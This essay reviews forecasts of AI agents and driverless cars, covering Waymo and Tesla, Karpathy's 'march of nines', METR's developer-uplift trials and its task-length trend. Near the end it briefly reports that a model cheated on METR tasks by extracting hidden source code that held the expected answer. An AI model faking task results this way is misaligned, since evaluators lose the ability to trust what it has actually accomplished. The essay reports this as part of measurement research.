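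Brooks doesn't fully accept that he was wrong about San Francisco, because people still help the cars. When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, a person in a remote centre can look at the car's camera images and send it guidance. Waymo doesn't publish how often this happens, but Brooks writes that people believe it is every few miles. The company also pays gig workers about $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. Brooks has added a category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on people the public can't see.

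He is right that a taxi without a driver saves less money if someone has to keep rescuing it. But a passenger in San Francisco can summon a car with nobody in it, and in 2018 most people would have called that driverless. His prediction compared the service to Uber's and didn't mention remote helpers, so his new category only partly excuses it.

"No earlier than" forecasts are also easier to get right than they look. Brooks's prediction holds if driverless taxis reach 50 cities in 2028, in 2045 or never, and fails only if he was too pessimistic. But he sometimes grades himself more harshly than the wording requires. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. They were below 8.5% for most of 2025, so the prediction was safe as worded, but he wrote that he had been "way too optimistic".

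### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 American cities in late October 2026 and listed 15 more as coming next, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Alphabet's chief executive said Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 300 million miles, as reported in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). In January, Brooks noted that Waymo hadn't yet promised to serve any place that gets real snow. It opened in Denver, which does, in September, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026).

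Even so, Waymo, which Brooks credits with a record of keeping its promises, was behind its own plan. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By late October it had added about nine.

Waymo's business is also much less mature than its driving. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California, where Waymo gives roughly 357,000 rides a week, its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

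Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. In July Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a human monitor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later it reported 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and in October the total passed 3 million. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but that figure may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Even if all 10 million were unsupervised, Tesla's total would be about a thirtieth of Waymo's.

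The July safety claim was weak evidence. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so an ordinary driver would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Tesla also chose the word "notable" and can decide what it covers.

Still, Brooks was wrong to dismiss Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on a path to becoming a real service and that its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, was years away from realistic deployment. Tesla removed the human monitors from some of its Austin cars that same month, and Cybercabs were carrying passengers there by September. Musk's record was a good reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to think that Tesla would never run a driverless service. Karpathy's forecast was better. He told Patel in October 2025 that Waymo had started earlier but Tesla's approach was more scalable. A year later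 Tesla had more driverless cars registered in Texas than Waymo did, although a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

### Karpathy's case for a decade

Karpathy discussed agents in the same interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The claim that 2025 was the "year of agents" had irritated him, and he thought "decade of agents" was more accurate. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern a company might hire. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post of the same title that this was stricter than his own definition. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before his post. Fortune (2025) made the forecast sound gloomier by reporting "at least a decade", when Karpathy had said "about a decade" and called himself an optimist.

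Karpathy used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but he thought they weren't intelligent enough to do an employee's job. They couldn't operate a computer well, and they didn't remember what someone had told them.

Karpathy's work on self-driving cars had made him distrust demonstrations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought the product was nearly ready. Eleven years later he still didn't consider self-driving finished, because to him it will be finished only when people no longer need a driving licence.

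He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and so on. With *k* nines the failure rate is

10^(−k)

Karpathy claims that each extra nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. The first nine is enough for an impressive demonstration, and the product looks 90% finished to outsiders. But if customers need five nines, the engineers have done only a fifth of the work.

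Karpathy estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from one nine to five would take seven to ten years, which is close to the decade he forecast for agents, though he didn't calculate his forecast that way. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and after about 15 years of watching people make predictions, "it just feels like a decade to me."

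Some of that experience came from his own mistakes. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It learned by trial and error, but it so rarely stumbled on the right actions that it had almost nothing to learn from. The idea was sound, and labs now build such agents, but they start from language models that didn't exist then. He concluded that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build complete agents before they had the parts.

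### The arithmetic of long tasks

Agents need many nines because a long job gives them many chances to fail. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any failure ruins the job, then it completes *n* steps with probability

p^n

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
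| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right therefore fails nearly two-thirds of 20-step jobs, even though it would look excellent to someone watching a single step.

The last column also connects Karpathy's nines with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Each extra nine lets an agent do jobs about ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, each nine takes 23 months, about the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. If it doubles every 3.6 months, each nine takes a year. Steady exponential growth in task length can therefore describe the same progress as adding nines at a steady rate. Going from one nine to five takes nearly eight years on the slower trend and four on the faster one, so someone can accept Karpathy's account of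 the nines and still think a decade is too long.

The formula is too harsh on an agent that notices its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, catches 80% of its errors and tries those steps once more, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%

The agent's chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%, or to 59% if it catches only half its errors. Better checking can help as much as a better model, as Spotify found when it added a judge to its coding agent.

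This works only if the second attempt has a decent chance of succeeding. An agent that misunderstands what its user wants will probably misunderstand it again, and may approve its own wrong answer. Errors it misses can be worse than the formula assumes, because the agent builds later steps on them.

Even the best models can be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. That is less than one nine of reliability (90%).

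The two scores differed because the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong on roughly a tenth of the questions, rather than failing the same few every time. That is encouraging for agents that can check their work, since another attempt might well succeed. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. If an agent that works from screenshots doesn't see a button, more reasoning can't make up for it. The questions aren't typical of office work, and the researchers chose them because models had trouble with them, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions.

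### Where agents differ from cars

The biggest weakness in the comparison between driverless cars and AI agents is that a coding agent can usually try again after a mistake, while a car that pulls out in front of a lorry can't. The agent works on a copy of the code and can throw a change away if the tests fail. Much programming therefore needs only a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones, rather than the very low first-attempt failure rate that driving needs.

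Karpathy replies that serious software is more like driving than it looks. A mistake in a hobby project hardly matters, but one in production code could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and an AI that writes code without stopping would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. With the same error rate per line, it would cause a serious failure far more often. Both points are good, but they concern code already in use, and a company can let an agent write code freely while being strict about what the company releases.

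Other office work falls in between. An agent can redraft an email many times, but it can't undo sending it, paying a supplier or deleting a customer's records. Karpathy's comparison is strongest for jobs made up mostly of irreversible steps like these. Companies can keep a person in charge of those steps, much as Waymo does with its remote staff, but then the agent saves less labour.

That arrangement can also fail all at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo had enough staff to help a few cars at a time, but not a whole fleet with the same problem. A company that runs thousands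 of copies of one agent faces the same risk. If a supplier redesigns its website, every copy may get stuck that morning and need help from the same few people.

Agents have a clearer advantage in needing less new hardware. Waymo had 1,500 cars in service in May 2025 and was having about 2,000 more built in Arizona. It has to buy, clean, charge and park every one, and in October 2026 it borrowed $5 billion to keep expanding. An AI company can offer a new agent to customers everywhere on the day the agent is ready, and another copy needs only the computing power to run it. When Patel made this point, Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." He added that agents for everyone would still need an enormous amount of computing power. But a data centre can run any model, so AI companies don't have to build a new one for each type of work.

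Coding agents can also be updated faster than driverless cars. Tesla and Waymo can send new software to their cars overnight, but they first have to show that it is safe, and measuring how often rare accidents happen takes millions of miles of driving. A coding team can run thousands of automatic tests on a new model in an afternoon.

Patel also objected that self-driving engineers spent years teaching cars to recognize things and respond sensibly to the unexpected, such as a person waving traffic down the road, while modern AI models start with much of that common sense. Putting them into a new job might then be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this models start with, since they still have many gaps. Waymo's record supports Patel's comparison. The company took about a decade to get from Karpathy's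 perfect ride to a public service in San Francisco, but then added about nine cities in less than nine months.

### What happened to coding agents

Coding agents improved sharply within about two months of the interview. In early 2026 Karpathy wrote, with some caveats, that they basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. Willison puts the change slightly earlier, in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. He gives the example of Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, who contributed code only occasionally for most of the year and much more from December to February. People who were constantly interrupted could program again because an agent would keep working while they were in a meeting.

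At the time of the interview, Karpathy was running an education company, and he said he didn't think he would make a unique difference at an AI lab. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the initial training of its models, and planned to form a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. 杨 (2026), in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*, describes his role and reports that in July he denied a rumour that he had left. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Je rejoins Anthropic »*, treats his hiring as a sign that Anthropic was betting on automating its own research.

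Karpathy doesn't seem to have replaced his ten-year forecast with another date. His new job suggests that he found agents useful enough to build a research group around, but it is also consistent with expecting them to need until 2035 to match an employee.

His forecast can't prove too optimistic before about 2035, but agents could arrive sooner than he predicted, and whether they already have depends on what counts as an agent. He had said "an employee or an intern", which are very different standards. OpenAI announced an automated research intern eleven months after the interview. If that counts, Karpathy was wrong by about nine years. But that October OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours. A company might accept that from an intern, but it wouldn't keep an employee who needed that much help.

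Karpathy's comparison with driverless cars was a poor guide to how fast coding would change. Coding had automatic tests and allowed endless retries, so it needed fewer nines of reliability than driving. He underestimated the pace of change even though he used the tools every day and knew the field as well as anyone. His doubts about agents that see and use computers have held up better, judging by how many of the exam's errors came from images.

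### Companies that aren't ready

Some application builders think a reliable agent would still have trouble in a typical company. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management company Box, has argued that agents need the right information, which in large companies is often scattered across old systems behind complicated permissions. He expects that companies will have to reorganize their work around agents before they see much benefit. Levie has a commercial interest in this view, but Ramp's engineers also look for missing information when their coding agent fails.

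A better model won't clean up a company's files or decide who may read them, so this kind of delay doesn't shrink automatically as AI improves. Driverless cars have also faced obstacles outside the technology itself. Karpathy mentioned the protesters who disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and asked what the equivalent would be for agents. He also wondered how the law and insurers would treat agents. A company that lets an agent sign contracts will need to know who pays when it signs a bad one, however rarely that happens.

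## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Karpathy used coding agents every day and still misjudged how fast they would improve. Daily users can also misjudge their current uplift, which is how much faster they work with AI than without it. To estimate it, developers have to compare the time a job took with AI to their guess of how long it would have taken without AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

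METR tested developers' estimates in a randomized trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then assigned at random, with even odds, to be done with AI allowed or without it. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of jobs should have been about equally hard, so any large difference in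 time was probably due to AI.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The trial's estimate of a 19% slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI didn't save these developers 20% of their time than that it slowed them down by 19%.

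The developers' estimates barely changed after they did the work. They did each job either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times for the same job and had little to correct their impressions with. Their forecasts were still closer to the measured result than the experts' were, so they may have learned something from using the tools.

The result applies to an unusually difficult setting for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, AI sped up programmers building a very basic web server by 56%. That task was more like an exercise, and models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

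### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

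METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another didn't complete any of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI.

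A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

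METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, even with assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate, but it had to infer the effect on unmeasured work.

The refusals show that developers liked having AI, but this is weak evidence that it made them faster, because developers in the first trial thought AI was helping while it slowed them down.

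A newer method avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which further trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants couldn't choose an easier task or withhold one from the study. But the pilot used a single task with a clear score, and its result measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total benefit of AI.

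### Speed and value in surveys

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who refuse to work without AI, but they rely on respondents' own impressions, which the 2025 trial gave reason to doubt. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

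The answers differ partly because people take on different work when they have AI. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours a week on her usual work and ten hours using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 50 hours by hand. Without AI, her 40-hour week of work would have taken 80 hours, so she could say that AI doubled her speed. But if the dashboard is only as valuable as 15 hours of her usual work, she has produced the equivalent of 45 hours of that work, a gain of about 12%.

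METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed. They may have become more careful after seeing the 2025 trial, or they may have overreacted to it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey may also have attracted keen AI users, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

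Estimates based on records of the work have a similar weakness. METR also used transcripts from January 2026 to estimate how much time Claude Code saved seven of its technical staff. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but only on tasks the staff had given to Claude Code. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Both exercises give upper limits on the time saved, because without AI people would have skipped some of the work or done it more simply.

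Anthropic's staff report larger gains than most. In late 2025, 132 of its engineers reported a 50% increase in productivity, according to O'Reilly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. In May, METR reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with the sample size and framing, and because calibrated answers are hard to get.

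### More code and a queue for review

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in the code its engineers merge is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Code volume, time saved and finished work can give very different figures. For example, a hypothetical team takes five hours to write each feature and five to review it. AI cuts the writing to one hour but doubles the lines of code, and review still takes five hours. Each feature now takes six hours instead of ten, so in the same working hours the team finishes about 1.7 times as many features but produces about 3.3 times as much code.

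| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write a feature | 5 hours | 1 hour | 5 times as fast |
| Time to review a feature | 5 hours | 5 hours | None |
| Features finished in 100 hours | 10 | 16.7 | 1.7 times as many |
| Lines of code in 100 hours | 2,000 | 6,667 | 3.3 times as many |

A programmer on this team could truthfully report writing code five times as fast, although the team finishes only 1.7 times as many features. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could finish only 20 features, twice as many as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If code is written five times as fast but its extra length makes each review take 7.5 hours, the team finishes 11.8 features.

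Kwa used an economic model to estimate what eight times as much code means for research. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and code output rises by a factor *M*, their total output rises by

*M*^*β*

For people who spend half their time coding, writing eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up important code less than minor code. If AI also uses more lines to do the same job, the figure could fall to around two. Kwa cites an estimate that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power.

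Applying the same formula to the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter gives 6.7 times the output, up from 2.8 a quarter earlier. A more likely explanation is that much of the extra code was less useful. Kwa warns that people write a lot of barely useful code when it takes almost no effort.

Two large studies followed code through to finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from about 700 companies that monitor their engineering teams with the same service. Companies adopted AI at different times, so the economists could compare changes at those that already had coding agents with changes at those that didn't. The comparison is valid if the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. In the August version of the paper, agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the number of completed work items didn't rise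 by a statistically significant amount, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers also found no sign that the items had become larger.

The November version, which has data up to August 2026, is a little more favourable to AI, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Lines of code rose by 44%. Completed items rose by 13.7%, which is slightly above the limit in the earlier version and only borderline significant. Proposed changes took 56% longer to get approval. Companies moved people from writing code to reviewing it, and bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly. People who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, so adding reviewers is difficult.

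Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the gains from AI shrank more sharply between code and finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared adopters of AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but releases by only 20%. Releases vary in size, so counting them may miss some improvement. The economists also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, but total use of those apps in their first three months hadn't.

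Someone who watches an agent write code all day could easily overestimate how much more software is reaching customers. But the bottleneck in code review may not last. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which lets agents review, fix and approve changes (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace and 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. A forecast based on today's review times could therefore be much too low if agents can replace reviewers without letting more mistakes through.

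### How a biased estimate moves a forecast

Some forecasts of superintelligence also depend on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up developers. The AI Futures Project has a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that matters more to a company than the company's human programmers. It used to predict when this milestone would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, which they preferred because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long a task it could complete.

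The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If uplift is now *u*, its excess over one doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the required 4.2 doublings would take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the wait changes with other inputs.

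| Uplift today | Doubling time | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 26 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months |

An error in the level of uplift usually has a limited effect on the forecast date. If the true uplift is 1.5 instead of 2, one more doubling is needed, which moves the date back by five months. The error is serious only when uplift is close to 1. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the result for new developers in METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. An error in the trend affects every remaining doubling, so if the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the remaining time doubles.

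The forecasters took the trend partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. They accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the bias wouldn't change the trend much unless it had grown significantly.

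The gap between how much developers think AI speeds them up and the value it adds could well have grown, because people may give models more low-value work as the models improve. If Anthropic's true uplift rose from 1.25x to only 1.75x while staff reported 4x, the gain above 1x doubled every 4.4 months rather than every two. Anthropic's polls have also ranged from fewer than 20 people for two of its models to 130 for Mythos Preview, so changes in who answered could account for some of the rise in reported uplift.

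A constant bias can also distort the trend. If developers always report 1.5 times their true uplift, they report a rise from 2 to 4 when the true rise is from 1.33 to 2.67. The reported gain over working without AI (uplift minus one) triples, from 1 to 3, while the true gain grows fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.67. The overstated level makes a forecast too early and the understated growth makes it too late, so correcting only one of these errors could make the forecast worse.

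Developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84, and the formula can't extrapolate from a number below one. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated their uplift in March 2025, early in the trial, at 1.3. They were different people from the trial's developers and did different jobs, so the trial doesn't prove them wrong, but it makes their starting point doubtful.

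The same respondents estimated an uplift of 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. According to their reports, uplift minus one had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, uplift would reach 4.3 by March 2027. The respondents expected growth to slow sharply, so extrapolating from their reports can produce earlier dates than they would forecast.

The AI Futures Project limits its reliance on self-reports by also using task length and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. METR could still provide a better estimate of speedup by repeating its fixed-task experiment with each new model and measuring how much faster people get from one release to the next, instead of asking them.

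## METR's task-length trend and forecasts for 2026

Several of the forecasts described so far depend on the task time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, counted in hours of human work. Sequoia, for example, extrapolated it to tasks that would take a person a century by 2037. The measure has no maximum, unlike ordinary test scores, which stop rising once models answer nearly every question. But METR needs tasks long enough to find a model's limit, and in 2026 it didn't have enough of them.

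### How METR measures task length

METR first times people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

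METR then gives a model the same instructions and some tools, runs it six times on each task, and checks suspicious successes for cheating, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Finally it fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

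The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks at that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

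METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. GPT-5's was only 25 minutes, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted when the result came out. Builders care about this figure because customers will rarely pay for a product that fails half the time. Even at 80%, someone has to find and repair the one job in five that fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about 30 seconds, though nobody has tested whether the curve holds there.

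### Seven months, 89 days and 3.6 months

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

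In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. When it recalculated the horizons of existing models, GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models hadn't changed, but the trend became steeper, with the doubling time since the start of 2024 falling from 109 days to 89.

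| Estimate published | Period or tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | Models from 2025 | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, old tasks | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | 3.6 months |

In November Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching a task length of 27 hours. That growth is about twice as fast as the original trend but slower than METR's January estimate. The tasks and the period covered changed along with the models, so the table doesn't show progress speeding up steadily.

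The original trend was a useful forecast but much too slow. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about six hours by November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR reported. A doubling every four months gives almost exactly 27 hours. A forecast based on the hint of faster progress in 2024 would have been much more accurate than one based on the six-year average.

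### How much to trust the numbers

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as such people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise horizons by 28–47%.

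An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it cancels when comparing one model with another. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, as it would if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people and so recorded times that were too short for those tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened without more data from METR.

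Equal proportional increases in task length may also not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily at greater lengths. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Horizons kept growing quickly after models passed this easier range in early 2025, which is some evidence that the range didn't create the trend.

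*How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, METR's data also included only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a lab could have improved its models' horizons by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

By June 2026, cheating had also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. A builder might count them as failures, since an agent that fakes a result has not done the job, but finding hidden code also takes considerable skill.

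### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 implied a bit less than 20 hours, and that she raised this to a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

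Within weeks METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model failed too few of the longest tasks to show clearly where its limit was. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, it completed 14 at least some of the time. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

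In March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her forecast "much too conservative". She doubted that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such rapid progress. She guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR would be able to measure it.

The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original median of 24. Her question was about the longest horizon METR reported, and she had expected that measuring it would require new tasks, so the new figure counts. Her three percentiles imply an 80% chance of more than 15 hours, a 50% chance of more than 24 and a 20% chance of more than 40. With an outcome of 27, their average Brier score is 0.11. The year wasn't quite over, but at a doubling every 3.6 months the record would reach only about 35 hours by 31 December, still below 40.

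However, the 12-hour and 27-hour horizons aren't directly comparable. If they were, the horizon would have taken seven or eight months to double during 2026, but METR reported 3.6 months. At METR's rate, a 27-hour horizon implies only five to seven hours for a model released in February. Either Opus 4.6 never had a 12-hour horizon, which the low end of its confidence interval allows, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the latter is also possible.

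The grade for Cotra's forecast depends on which explanation is right. If 12 hours was correct on the old tasks, growth at METR's rate would have brought the best models to roughly 45–70 hours on that scale by autumn. That would be above Cotra's 80th percentile, and her average Brier score would be 0.31, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% each time. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours looks too high on either scale, though the uncertainty doesn't rule it out.

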